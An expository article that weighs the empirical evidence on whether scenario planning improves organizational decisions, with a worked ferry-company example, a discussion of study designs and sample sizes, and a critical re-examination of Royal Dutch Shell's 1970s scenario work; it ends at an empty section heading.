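# Does scenario planning improve organizational decisions? The empirical evidence

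## What is scenario planning, and how is it meant to improve decisions?

Scenario planning is a structured process in which a group builds or studies several contrasting accounts of the future and uses them to examine its strategy. Each account, called a scenario, describes one way the future could plausibly unfold and is not meant as a forecast. Companies, government departments and charities use the method, mostly for decisions that are hard to reverse and take years to prove right or wrong.

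Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, credit scenario planning with changing how managers see their situation, countering narrow thinking and overconfidence, and making strategies more flexible. They are scholars and advocates of the method, introducing a journal issue devoted to it, and they call its advantages "proven". Each claim needs to be checked separately, because showing that people think differently requires different evidence from showing that a company performs differently.

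In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions and found more agreement about what a scenario is than writers on the subject had long claimed. By their synthesis, a scenario is set in the future, concerns forces outside the organization, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set of real alternatives. A single account of the year 2035 therefore does not qualify, however well researched it is. Scenario planning also involves using the scenarios to plan, so a group that writes four and files them away has developed scenarios but has not done scenario planning.

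A forecaster, by contrast, names the most likely outcome, ideally with a probability, and others can later check the forecast against events. Best, base and worst cases are a forecast with a margin on either side. Summarizing work on how firms value investments, Chermack and colleagues note that analysts who use these cases often leave out competitors' moves and disruptive change. Sensitivity analysis is narrower still, because the analyst changes one variable and holds everything else constant. In a scenario, several things change together for connected reasons.

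### Origins and spread

Modern scenario planning began in the United States and France in the 1950s. Herman Kahn wrote out the courses a war might take while at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the military. The word "scenario" came from film. Spaniol and Rowland repeat an account in which the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it after Hollywood had replaced it with "screenplay", and Kahn liked it because it suggested a story more than a forecast. In France, Gaston Berger developed a school called *la prospective*, whose planners work from the futures they would prefer. Pierre Wack later made the method famous in business at Royal Dutch Shell, where the first scenario project dates from around 1970, though how much the company benefited from it is a separate question. Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, links Wack with intuitive logics,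 an approach in which a group judges its scenarios by plausibility instead of probability. *Scenario thinking* adds early British work in public policy that many histories leave out.

Estimates of how many organizations use scenario planning today depend heavily on how a survey defines it. The newest figure comes from *AFP Survey Reveals Structured Scenario Planning Separates Top-Performing Corporate Finance Teams* (2026), published by the Association for Financial Professionals, a professional body for corporate finance staff. Of the 332 practitioners the association surveyed in August and September 2025, 38 percent used "structured scenario planning", compared with 89 percent who used contingency planning and 90 percent who used lists of risks and opportunities. The association's definition requires only that a team consider a range of circumstances and project the outcomes, so the 38 percent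 may well include practitioners who build spreadsheet projections without any stories.

The one long-running survey series shows large swings in reported use. The consulting firm Bain has asked executives about their management tools since 1993, when "scenario and contingency planning" drew moderate interest. This category is wider than scenario planning, since Bain's *Management Tools* includes plans for coping with sudden market changes and disruptions. *The next best thing to a crystal ball*, also from Bain, says that some years after the attacks of September 2001, 69 percent of surveyed executives reported growing use of the tool and satisfaction with it. In 2014, respondents picked it as one of the two tools that would gain most. But by the autumn of 2017, according to Bain's *Management Tools & Trends*, use had dropped from a peak of 70 percent to 19 percent among 1,268 managers. Managers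 were reporting fewer tools overall by then, 7.5 on average against 16.1 in 2002, but that is a fall of about half, while use of scenario and contingency planning fell by nearly three quarters.

Some evidence on who uses scenario planning comes from *Exploring How Experience and Learning Curves Decrease the Time Invested* (Ramirez, Bhatti and Tapinose, 2019), which surveyed graduates of a university course in the method and analysed 128 exercises. For-profit organizations made up 52 percent of the sample, and more respondents worked in government than in any other sector. Because all the respondents had trained in scenario planning, the survey cannot show how common the practice is. Even with this training, 27 of the 162 respondents with usable answers had not taken part in an exercise since the course.

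None of these figures shows that the scenarios influenced a decision. In a study described by Chermack and colleagues, Belinda Wade and others examined the public climate reports of 24 major Australian companies. Most companies gave little detail on how they had built their scenarios or how the scenarios had informed strategy. Only some could point to concrete changes in investment, business model or risk management, though a survey would count all 24 as users of scenario planning.

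### One exercise, step by step

A hypothetical ferry company runs two old ships between a mainland town and an island, and it must replace one within four years. Its managers must decide what to order, and they choose to look fifteen years ahead.

They begin by listing driving forces, meaning the outside developments that could change their business. Facilitators often prompt for political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal ones. The ferry managers list a possible bridge to the island, the price of diesel, the cost of batteries, a shortage of crew and the ageing of the islanders. The islanders will age whatever happens, so ageing goes into every scenario. The managers then choose two of the remaining forces, the bridge and the diesel price, because both are important to the business and hard to predict. Two possibilities for each force make four combinations, and the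 managers write a short story about each one.

- *Same Old Crossing*: the government shelves the bridge and diesel stays cheap.
- *Quiet Ships*: there is no bridge, a carbon tax makes diesel expensive, and the state subsidizes charging points at the pier.
- *Sunday Drivers*: the bridge opens, diesel is cheap, and residents take their cars across.
- *Empty Car Deck*: the bridge opens, diesel is expensive, commuters switch to a bus, and the ferry keeps only its summer visitors.

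Next they test each option in each story. The figures below, also invented, show profit or loss over fifteen years in millions of euros.

| Option | Same Old Crossing | Quiet Ships | Sunday Drivers | Empty Car Deck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large diesel ship | +12 | +1 | −9 | −14 |
| Large battery ship | +6 | +11 | −10 | −8 |
| Small ship, with the right to buy a second in year five | +7 | +6 | −1 | −2 |
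| Licensing crews to work other routes | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |

Suppose the company could survive a loss of at most 3 million. An option is robust if it stays within that limit in all four scenarios, and contingent if it is acceptable only in some. Both large ships are contingent, because either would lose more than 3 million if the bridge opened. The small ship and the crew licences are robust, and the licences make money in every scenario. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, call a step like the licences a "no regret" move. They present it alongside staged investments, in which a firm pays a little now for the right to go further once it knows more. The right to a second ship is one such investment, and the managers would now watch for signs of which scenario is coming true, such as money for a bridge survey in the government's budget.

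If the ferry company had used best, base and worst cases, it might have chosen 400,000 passengers a year as the base case, 360,000 as the worst and 440,000 as the best. In all three cases, people would still need a ferry.

The choice between the ships in the table still depends on how likely the bridge is. If the chance of a bridge is *p*, and cheap and expensive diesel are equally likely, the large battery ship earns 8.5 − 17.5*p* on average and the small ship earns 6.5 − 8*p*. The battery ship therefore earns more on average whenever *p* is below about 21 percent. A manager who thinks the bridge is very unlikely has a case for the battery ship, provided that she is right and can find someone to share the possible loss. Planners in the intuitive-logics tradition do not normally attach probabilities to their scenarios. Their method can help managers identify the question their decision depends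 on, but the managers still have to answer it.

Real exercises follow much the same pattern. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a chemical producer, Alchemy, that tested its supply chain strategy for the Asia-Pacific region against four scenarios around 2011. By mid-2014, the initiatives suited to most of the scenarios had gone ahead smoothly, and the company was suspending those suited to only one. The company seems to have kept to the exercise's sorting of initiatives, although managers might have dropped the narrower ones anyway.

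### From exercise to better outcomes

Scenario planning is meant to improve participants' mental models, so that their confidence in their judgements better matches their accuracy. They would then make different choices, and their organization would do better as a result. Crawford describes the aim of an exercise similarly, saying that it challenges perspectives to make thinking more flexible and so help the organization survive and succeed. She quotes Wack's wish that "managers would question their own model of reality and change it when necessary".

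A mental model is a person's understanding of what matters in a situation and what causes what. A cook who believes that bland soup always lacks salt will add salt even when the soup needs lemon. Managers at the ferry company might believe that profits depend on the price of fuel, and the exercise might lead them to add the transport ministry as another influence. To test for such a change, a researcher could have the managers draw a map of causes before and after the exercise, and have a similar group do the same before and after an ordinary planning meeting. Participants' own reports that the workshop changed their thinking are weaker evidence, because people who have given up two days want to believe the time was well spent. The exercise can also make a mental model worse, for example by leaving the managers preoccupied with a bridge that no government will ever build.

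Paul Schoemaker's 1995 article *Scenario Planning*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, offers the method as a remedy for overconfidence and tunnel vision. Overconfidence means being surer of one's judgements than their accuracy warrants. For example, someone is overconfident if they are 90 percent sure that the drive to the airport takes between 40 and 50 minutes, but three trips in ten fall outside that range. The article opens with Newton Baker, an American Secretary of War so certain that aircraft could not sink battleships that he volunteered to stand on one while a general tried to bomb it. A related error is framing bias, which is choosing differently when the same options are presented as gains or as losses. Shoppers who don't mind missing a discount for cash may resent a surcharge for cards, even though the prices are identical.

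A researcher can test people's 90 percent ranges by checking whether, over many judgements, about nine out of ten true values fall inside them. Wider ranges alone prove little, because a range such as zero to a billion in sales is too wide to be useful to a manager. To test for framing effects, the researcher words a choice as a gain for half the participants and as a loss for the other half, then checks whether the scenario exercise narrows the gap between the two groups. Judgement does not always improve. In a note to the same article, Schoemaker reports that people asked to give reasons for extreme outcomes sometimes narrowed their ranges because they found the reasons incredible. *Scenario thinking* goes further and challenges the method's usefulness for strategic management.

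Even if judgement improves, choices may not change. One reason is strategic persistence, which means staying with a once successful strategy after conditions have changed. For example, a café that did well from office lunches might keep the same menu and hours after the offices have emptied. Chermack and colleagues report that in 2006 many leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic and preferred to assume that the centre would continue to dominate the field. Advocates hope scenario planning will replace this persistence with strategic flexibility, the ability to change course cheaply. A family that rents for a year in a new city before buying a house has this flexibility, but has to pay rent for that year.

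The cleanest way to test whether a scenario exercise changes choices is to randomly assign people to do the exercise or not, then give both groups the same options. In a working company, researchers need at least a record of what the managers favoured beforehand. Neither comparison shows that the new choice is better. Better judgement also may not lead to a new choice. The ferry managers may take the bridge seriously and still order the large diesel ship because the bank will lend only for that ship.

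Better outcomes are the hardest benefit to prove, because researchers would have to follow comparable organizations for years, some that used scenario planning and some that didn't. A single case can mislead in either direction. If nobody builds the bridge and diesel stays cheap, the cautious ferry company earns 7 million where a reckless one earns 12, but its decision may still have been right given what the managers knew. Simple comparisons of users with non-users can't show that scenario planning caused the difference. The Association for Financial Professionals says that teams using structured scenario planning "significantly outperform" their peers, partly on the grounds that they finish a budget in 8.1 weeks on average against 9.2. But a well-run finance department might both use scenario planning and finish its budget sooner without either causing the other.

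Each of the four steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed, so modest doubts about each add up quickly. If each step succeeded 70 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones had, all four would succeed in about 24 percent of cases. Scenario planning can also help in other ways. Chermack and colleagues cite research in which participants came to trust one another more, which may help them carry out a strategy better without improving their judgment of the future. In that case, the gain in performance would be real but wouldn't be evidence that the exercise had reduced anyone's overconfidence.

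## Why is its benefit so hard to measure?

Companies pay for scenario exercises to get better results, but results are the hardest thing to trace back to an exercise. In 2005, for example, the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a planning team wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre acted as an "integrator" between NASA, private companies and foreign partners. The centre's leaders rejected the scenarios at a retreat in 2006, but the centre eventually formed alliances, created the post of chief technologist and adopted some of the scenarios' vocabulary. Chermack and colleagues, summarizing a study led by a researcher with more than thirty years at NASA, credit the exercise with setting off these changes.

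The exercise may have helped, but to find out, we would need to know what the same centre would have decided and achieved without it, which nobody can observe. NASA itself began paying private companies to develop cargo spacecraft in 2006, so the centre would probably have had to work with such companies even if nobody had written a scenario. We can't tell from the known facts whether the scenarios led its managers to do so some years sooner or only gave them words for a change that was coming anyway.

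### Users differ from non-users to begin with

In place of the counterfactual, researchers usually compare firms that use scenario planning with firms that don't. In *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, a review of the research, Balarezo and Nielsen (2017) point out that the method takes so much money and staff time that mainly financially solid companies can afford it. Users would then be richer than non-users even if the exercises did nothing. This is a selection effect, a difference that existed before the planning but looks like its result. It is also reverse causality, since the profits pay for the planning.

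The bias can also run the other way. Balarezo and Nielsen cite a 1983 study by Linneman and Klein, which found that scenario use rose sharply among American firms after a series of external shocks. They also cite a 1984 survey of 166 firms by Malaska and others, which linked scenario use to unpredictable environments. If firms in trouble are the ones that plan, a comparison will make planning look useless or even harmful. A researcher who doesn't know which bias is stronger can't tell whether a survey overstates or understates the benefit. Adjusting for size, industry and past profit helps, but it doesn't account for an unusually curious chief executive who commissions scenarios and would have spotted the trouble without them.

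The benefit is also hard to measure when firms plan after a shock, because results tend to recover after an unusually bad year anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. If half of the variation in firms' yearly results reflects lasting differences between them and half is luck, a firm that finishes 20 points below the average will, on average, finish only 10 points below it the next year, because the bad luck doesn't carry over. If its managers hold a scenario exercise in between, they may well credit the exercise with the 10-point recovery. Comparing the firm with others that had an equally bad year and held no exercise would correct for this, but a company writing up its own success has little reason to do so.

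### Long waits, mixed methods and satisfied customers

The ferry company in the earlier example must order a ship within four years and will know after fifteen years whether it ordered the right one. At Shell, according to Balarezo and Nielsen, scenario planning took years and many rounds to have a positive effect on the organization. Over such a period a company changes its chief executive, buys a competitor and sells a division, and each of these can affect its results much more than scenario planning does. Researchers mostly settle for shorter periods. In one study in the review, on whether scenario planning helps an organization learn, researchers surveyed nine people at an American educational institution twice, three months apart. Their opinions could change in that time, but three months is far too short to see whether the institution did better as a result.

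In medicine, researchers overcome small samples by pooling trials, which works because the trials test much the same treatment. Scenario planning studies are harder to pool because the methods and their aims vary. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) counts 23 distinct ways to create scenarios, few of which researchers have tested. *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) compares nine published methods. One ends with the choice of a best response strategy, while another, Peter Schwartz's, is meant mainly to help the organization learn through conversation. A workshop that succeeds by Schwartz's standard might produce no strategy, so averaging the results of both methods would not measure the effect of either.

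The benefit is also hard to measure because the people reporting it often have a stake in it. Much of the literature consists of practitioners' accounts of their own work with clients, which Balarezo and Nielsen consider subjective and often biased. Consultants want to sell more workshops, and the client's strategy director has to justify the expense. Hodgkinson and Healey, in *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, call the many published success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" and recommend careful study of failures, since successes alone can't show where the method stops working. Questionnaires don't fully solve this problem. Chermack and Nimon's 2013 study of 129 people in eight organizations found that participants saw their organization as more open to learning after the exercises, but Balarezo and Nielsen note that it didn't assess whether anyone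 had learned anything.

### Good decisions that turn out badly

Even a perfect record of outcomes would reflect luck as well as skill, as with the cautious ferry company. Salo (2023), in *On the boundaries of experimental research on scenario planning*, remarks that Shell's scenarios would probably not have become so celebrated without the oil crisis of the 1970s. The quality of the planners' work before the crisis would have been the same either way.

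*Correspondence to what? Coherence to what?* (Harries, 2003) is about what makes scenario-based decisions good. The two terms in its title come from philosophical theories of truth. Dunwoody (2009) relates them to research on judgement in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*. Researchers can assess a judgement by its correspondence with the facts, or by its coherence, meaning whether the person's beliefs, aims and choices fit together. Dunwoody reports Hammond's claim that researchers will reach different conclusions about people's competence depending on which standard they choose.

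Scenarios are hard to judge by how well they match what happened. A planner who writes four contrasting scenarios knows that at least three of them won't happen, so nobody can count those three as errors. The remaining option is to judge the decision by its eventual profit, which depends partly on luck.

A coherence test, which checks whether a choice fits the managers' own beliefs, can be done much sooner. Suppose the ferry managers put the chance of a bridge at 30 percent and order the large battery ship. On their own figures, the small ship earns more on average once that chance passes about 21 percent, and the battery ship could also lose them more than they can survive. An outsider could point out the contradiction the same day. But if they put the chance at 2 percent while the government is already pouring the bridge's foundations, the same order would pass the test and still lose them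 at least 8 million euros.

So checking a decision for coherence can expose a bad one at the time managers make it, though a coherent decision can still be bad. Outcomes are a fair test only over many decisions, where luck averages out. A ferry company orders ships perhaps twice in a generation, so researchers who want to use outcomes must study many companies.

### How many firms would a fair test need?

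Every number in this example is assumed. Let a shock hit one firm in ten during the study. Let it cost an unprepared firm 30 points of value, a point being one percent of what the firm was worth, and let scenario planning cut that loss to 15. For a firm in trouble this is an enormous benefit. Averaged over all the firms that planned, most of which never met the shock, it is a tenth of 15, or 1.5 points. Finally, let firms' results vary for all sorts of reasons with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 30 points. The number of firms required in each group is

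*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation and *δ* is the average gain. The 1.96 reflects the usual threshold for statistical significance, which a practice with no effect would cross 5 percent of the time. The 0.84 reflects a power of 80 percent, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting the gain if it exists. With the assumed numbers, *n* = 2 × 7.84 × 900 / 2.25 = 6,272. A fair test would therefore need about 6,300 firms that plan and another 6,300 that don't, with chance deciding which firm does which. If the planning itself costs each firm half a point (also assumed), the net gain falls to 1 point and the requirement rises to about 14,100 per group.

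A study with 100 firms in each group would detect the 1.5-point gain only about 6 percent of the time. The result would be statistically significant only if the observed gain exceeded about 8 points, more than five times the true one. An impressive result from a small survey may therefore be mostly due to chance, even if scenario planning does help.

In principle, a study could use fewer firms by comparing only those that the shock hit. Among these firms, the assumed gain is the full 15 points, and the same formula gives about 63 firms per group. The researchers would need records showing which firms had planned before the shock. They would also have to identify the firms exposed to it without looking at their losses, because otherwise they would miss the best-prepared firms. And they would again be comparing firms that chose to plan with firms that chose not to, unless somebody had randomized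 about 630 firms into each group years earlier.

### What each design can rule out

The table ranks five kinds of study from weakest to strongest, according to how many other explanations each can exclude.

| Design | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony: participants or facilitators say that the exercise helped | Almost nothing, except that everybody disliked it | Wishful thinking, politeness, commercial interest |
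| Case history: a researcher reconstructs events from documents and interviews | That managers had already made the decision before the exercise, if dated records exist | What would have happened otherwise; whether only successes get written up |
| Survey correlation: users against non-users | That the pattern comes from one odd company; differences in size or industry, if the researcher adjusts for them | Reverse causality and every difference that nobody measured |
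| Pretest-posttest: the same people before and after | Standing differences between people who attend and people who don't | Other events in between, practice at the test, regression to the mean |
| Randomized experiment: chance decides who does the exercise | All of the above rivals, apart from the play of chance | Whether the result holds for real managers and real strategies |

Whether pretest-posttest studies or surveys should rank third is open to dispute. For measuring a change in thinking over a two-day workshop, a pretest-posttest study is clearly better, because little else happens in two days. For measuring company profits over five years, it may well be worse, because many firms start planning after a bad year, when profits might have recovered anyway.

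Ranking randomized experiments highest is less controversial. The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, which Derbyshire and colleagues cite, gives fully randomized experiments its top score of 5. Derbyshire and colleagues would require both random assignment, which makes the two groups comparable, and random sampling, which makes them resemble the wider population so that the result applies beyond the participants. They think no experiment on scenario planning has ever had both. The practical reason is that a researcher who sends half of a company's executives to a scenario workshop can't stop them from discussing it with the other half. Most experimenters have therefore used graduate students, who may think quite differently from people running a business.

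The formula above also explains why researchers have measured thinking and hypothetical choices instead of profits. If an exercise shifts scores on a test of judgement by half a standard deviation (again an assumption), an experimenter needs only about 63 people per group, which one researcher with one grant can manage. *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015), a study closer to practice, found that experts leaned towards more flexible investments after using scenarios, though preferring an investment in a study is not the same as spending money on it. The best evidence therefore concerns the early links between an exercise and its results, and evidence about the later links comes from weaker designs.

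Experiments on the early links are limited by the number of participants they need. People in a workshop influence one another, so a researcher may treat each group as one observation. A study that would need 63 individuals on each side then needs 63 groups, or 315 people on each side if they work in fives. Testing which version works for whom adds further requirements. Salo gives an example with four two-way choices: few scenarios or many, numbers or words, students or managers, and strangers or close colleagues. These make 16 combinations, so observing each one once with groups of five takes 80 participants. Nobody can take part twice, because the first exercise would affect the second. Salo still wants more experiments, but he expects them to yield general patterns and few reliable predictions about a particular company's workshop.

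### What reviewers have found

Balarezo and Nielsen searched two databases for peer-reviewed work published through 2015 and found 409 articles. They kept the 137 that contained theory, empirical evidence or a detailed case. They ruled out a meta-analysis, which pools results statistically, because too few of the studies were large and the field had no common framework. Only two of the studies tested whether scenario planning improves an organization's performance. One, of two British industries, found mild support for better financial results but worse results on some other measures. Its sample was small, and many variables were uncontrolled. The other drew on interviews with senior managers at nine companies, whose planning processes differed too much for a meaningful comparison.

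Balarezo and Nielsen conclude from this that the evidence does not support a link between scenario planning and performance. They are right, but studies this small would most likely have missed a real benefit of the size in the example above, so the failure to find a clear one is only weak evidence against the method. The mildly favourable results are weak evidence too, for the same reason.

Later reviewers are somewhat more favorable. In a doctoral thesis, *Scenario Planning Effectiveness, Creativity and the Shipping Industry*, Gökmen (2022) systematically reviewed the research and found evidence for several of the desired benefits, along with some undesirable effects on users. Gökmen concludes that the method may not suit everyone or every condition. Frith and Tapinos, who are sympathetic to scenario planning, complain that most writers describe how to do it and simply assert that it works.

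In the chapter *Evaluating effects of scenario planning*, Shardul Phadnis argues that the causal effects of scenario planning on decisions and outcomes "have undergone limited scrutiny". He compares the obstacles to those medical researchers face when they evaluate treatments, and borrows 13 of their research approaches to address them. Phadnis also co-wrote, with Chermack and four others, the 2026 article that calls the advantages of scenario planning "proven". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile unless "proven" means something like "familiar to people who have done it", and the chapter is the better guide to the state of the research.

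### Do such tests miss the point?

Many practitioners would object that profit figures and tests of judgement will not capture the benefit of scenario planning, because it works through conversation and learning. Chermack and colleagues call the process "somewhat elusive to define and measure" because it combines analysis with imagination. The objection has a long history in management research. Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organizations behave. Oliver (2023), who uses scenario planning to help practitioners manage uncertainty, prioritizes being useful to them over producing findings that generalize.

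Frith and Tapinos offer a more developed alternative, which is to ask how scenario planning works, for whom and in what circumstances, rather than whether it works. In an example they borrow from crime research, cameras in a car park might reduce theft because thieves fear being caught, or because the cameras remind drivers to lock their cars. Someone who knows which explanation is right will have a much better idea of where to put the next camera. This approach is sensible, and a company could use it to find out why one workshop went well and another didn't. But asking how scenario planning works assumes that it does work, which still has to be tested.

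The practitioners are right that a narrow test can miss a broad benefit. An experimenter who measures only overconfidence won't notice that the heads of two feuding departments have started talking, but a researcher could measure that too. Derbyshire and colleagues compare this to medicine, where doctors may expect a drug and social support to work best together but can still test each separately and then both at once. They add that whatever a group gains from an exercise should show up in its members' thinking. If managers have learned something, a researcher can ask them what they know now that they didn't know before.

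The conversation argument is harder to test because it needs a suitable comparison. Two days away from the office with a good facilitator might help a management team whatever they discuss. A fair test would give some teams a scenario exercise and others an ordinary strategy discussion of the same length, then check some months later what each team had learned and whether they had used it. If both groups did equally well, the benefit would be real, but the company could have had it without the scenarios. Wright, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Scenario Planning and Foresight*, also warn that foresight tools can narrow managers' expectations as well as challenge them, and participants who leave with narrower expectations may still feel that they have learned a great deal.

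In Derbyshire and colleagues' version of the ideal study, researchers would run an experiment on people taking part in a real company's scenario exercise, then repeat it in several other companies to see whether the effect appears in most of them. They believe a research council would be willing to fund it.

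## Did scenarios make Shell succeed?

Scenario planning became famous in business through the story of Royal Dutch Shell and the oil crisis of October 1973, when Arab exporters cut supplies and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. In the popular version, Shell's planners had already taken its managers through such a crisis on paper, so the company reacted faster than its rivals and climbed from seventh to second place among the big oil companies. The story has been influential. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, cite an American government report estimating that 85 percent of the scenario studies it surveyed followed or derived from Shell's process. Shell (2012), celebrating forty years of scenarios, placed them "at the heart of Shell's business".

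### What the planners told the managers

From 1965, Shell planned with a computer-driven system that looked six years ahead and assumed steady growth. Scenario planning replaced it. Pierre Wack, who ran the scenario team from 1971 to 1981, writes in *Scenarios* (1985) that the first four scenarios covered business as usual, much higher taxes in the oil-producing countries, slow economic growth, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, a history based partly on Wack's papers, dates their presentation to June 1971 and reports that it led almost nobody to act. Wack agrees, explaining that the scenarios put numbers on uncertainties managers already knew about but gave managers no basis for choosing between them.

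The team then asked what each exporting country would want. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and inflation would erode its savings, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would soon start to shrink, so it had reason to prefer higher prices to higher output. No exporter had both huge reserves and a use for all the income, yet Shell's plans assumed that somebody would keep pumping as much as customers wanted.

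In September 1972, Wack's team presented two families of scenarios to top management. In the first, supply fell short around 1975, when an agreement on oil taxes was due for renegotiation. The second was meant to show managers what they would have to believe to expect no shortage. One scenario in the second family required three "miracles": explorers would have to find enough oil in every promising region, exporters would have to sell it all against their own interests, and supply would have to escape interruption by war or accident, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's explorers put the chance of finding enough at 30 percent for each region. Even with only three regions, the chance of succeeding in all of them would be under 3 percent if the results were independent.

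By 1973 the planners were certain the disruption would come but did not know when. They told the exploration managers to expect to lose most of their concessions, and the refiners and shippers to expect slow growth. They also worked out how much Shell would regret its preparations if the crisis came five or fifteen years late.

Wack claims less for Shell's scenarios than his admirers do. After the 1972 presentation, top management extended scenario planning to the central offices and larger subsidiaries and decided to warn governments. But in the months that followed, "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. The 1973 set did better, he writes, and the events of that October convinced any managers who still had doubts. An embargo would have convinced them without any scenarios, so the planners could at most have helped these managers understand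 what was happening faster.

### Which decisions came after which scenarios?

If scenarios caused a decision, they must have come before it, and the decision should differ from what Shell would have done without them. The table applies this test to the decisions that Wack, his editors and other insiders link to the planners' work.

| Decision | Date | Earlier scenario work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
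| Warning governments of a shortage | Late 1972, with visits in October 1973 | September 1972 presentation | Other oil companies gave warnings too |
| Buying half of a nuclear reactor business | 1973 | 1971 scenarios with more coal and nuclear power | Shell lost money and sold out in 1981 |
| Slowing the building of refineries and tankers | Wack gives none | 1972 and 1973 scenarios | Nobody can check the order of events |
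| Giving subsidiaries more freedom | Wack gives none | 1973 scenarios | Shell was already unusually decentralized |
| Holding back a large expansion in chemicals | 1975 | Scenarios for 1975 to 1980 | The account comes from the man who argued for it |
| Selling surplus oil before prices fell | 1981 | Wack's editors name no particular scenario | Shell's traders may have had other reasons |

The legend of Shell's success with scenarios depends most on its refinery and tanker decisions, which have the least evidence behind them. Wack says executives were reluctant to slow construction during the boom of 1972 and early 1973, but he doesn't name a refinery they cancelled or a tanker they decided not to order.

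Even if Shell's managers cancelled some projects, the warning came too late to save much. Wack gives five years as a typical time to bring a new oil facility into service. If Shell started projects at a steady rate, those it began between September 1972 and October 1973 would make up about a fifth of everything under construction when the crisis broke. If the third of decision centres that acted controlled a third of the spending and stopped every new project, Shell would have avoided about 7 percent of that construction. A much bigger advantage would have to come from reacting faster than rivals after the crisis began, and testing that would require dated decisions from several companies.

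Shell's costly purchase of half of Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear company, is the clearest link between a scenario and a large investment. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) traces the purchase to Shell's early scenario work and quotes Jimmy Davidson, then head of planning, who recalled that the planners' work "resulted directly in the Group's investment in the fields of coal and nuclear". Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices. Anyone who relies on insiders' accounts to credit the scenarios with Shell's good decisions should also accept Davidson's account of their role in this bad one.

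The 1981 sale is better evidence for the method because Shell can be compared with other oil companies. The editors who introduced Wack's article report that the others were stockpiling oil after the Iran-Iraq war broke out, while Shell sold its excess before prices collapsed. Shell gained from acting differently, but the editors don't explain how the scenarios led to the sale.

### What the planners got wrong

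Michael Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and worked on the scenario team. His account of the forecasts is less flattering than Wack's. A Shell study from January 1971 put oil at no more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975. Two years later, even the "Energy Crisis" scenario, the most extreme in the set, went no higher than $6.15. Jefferson says he had privately told Shell's chairman to expect $10 to $12 and that the actual rise was in line with this, so the planners' worst case was little more than half of what happened. (His own guess is a fifty-year-old recollection that happens to make him look good.)

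Wack and Jefferson also differ on the recession. Wack writes that the planners' simulations led Shell to prepare for a far more serious economic decline than it might otherwise have expected. Jefferson found the growth and inflation estimates circulating in January 1974 too optimistic, and he says the damage was worse than Shell's subsidiaries had anticipated. Both accounts could be right if Shell prepared for a serious recession but still underestimated it.

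Later scenarios did no better as predictions. In October 1974 the team presented two scenarios, a turbulent world and a "New Belle Epoque" of peace and prosperity. Wack and his colleague Ted Newland took the second seriously, but most of the team thought it far too hopeful. In January 1976 the planners expected nuclear power to supply nearly half of electricity by 1990, though they also included a "nuclear disappointment" case. Nuclear power's share of worldwide electricity generation has never reached 20 percent.

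Many of Shell's scenarios went unused, which is a stronger objection than a wrong price because scenario planners don't promise predictions. Wilkinson, a former Shell scenario planner, and Kupers, a former Shell executive, interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team. They report that top management largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the company nearly closed the operation at least three times. In 2007 the team built a detailed model of world energy, but within a few years it didn't fit the financial crisis, the American shale gas boom or Germany's faster move to renewable energy. The model still helped the team present recession scenarios to Shell's executives within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008. In *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment*, Vecchiato (2019) studied Shell's ventures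 in Russia from 1994 to 2016 and found that the scenarios had missed some major developments there as well.

By 2013 Shell had produced 34 rounds of global and energy scenarios, usually with at least two scenarios in each. With that many, some were bound to resemble later events. One of the three from 1977, for example, included rising inflation and conflict in the Middle East, two years before the Iranian revolution. To count it as a success, we would have to know whether Shell's managers prepared more for it than for "Carter Miracle", a scenario in which the American president restored the world's confidence.

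### Did Shell really rise from seventh to second?

An online guide to scenario planning reports Shell's move from seventh to second without mentioning what the ranking measured. It can't have been production, because Wilkinson and Kupers put Shell's share of the world's oil and gas before the crisis at 10 percent. If six companies had been bigger, the seven together would have produced at least 70 percent. The Soviet Union alone produced about 15 percent of the oil, which would leave very little for all the other state companies and the many independent American producers. By sales, Shell was already second, behind Exxon, before 1973.

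Shell's share of world production has since fallen below 2 percent, largely because exporting countries took control of their own oil. This hurt its rivals too, so the fall is weak evidence about Shell's rank among them. The claim might still hold for some measure of profitability, but anyone repeating it should name the measure and the years.

If Shell did become more profitable than its rivals, there are other plausible reasons. It had long sold more oil than it produced, so it had less to lose than BP or Gulf when governments took over concessions. Its subsidiaries had always had a lot of freedom, partly because the group had two parent companies and two headquarters, and this may have helped them adapt to very different national policies after 1973. Wack credits the scenarios with increasing decentralization, but Shell would have entered the crisis with most of this advantage without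 them.

Turnbull notes that other companies besides Shell also warned governments of oil shortages, which was natural given the growing strength of OPEC, the exporters' organization. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, reports that Shell set up its long-term studies after learning that Exxon was working with material from the Hudson Institute, Herman Kahn's research organization. Wack does show that one respected rival was still badly overestimating future oil demand in 1978, but he doesn't print Shell's own estimate from that year for comparison.

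### How the story spread

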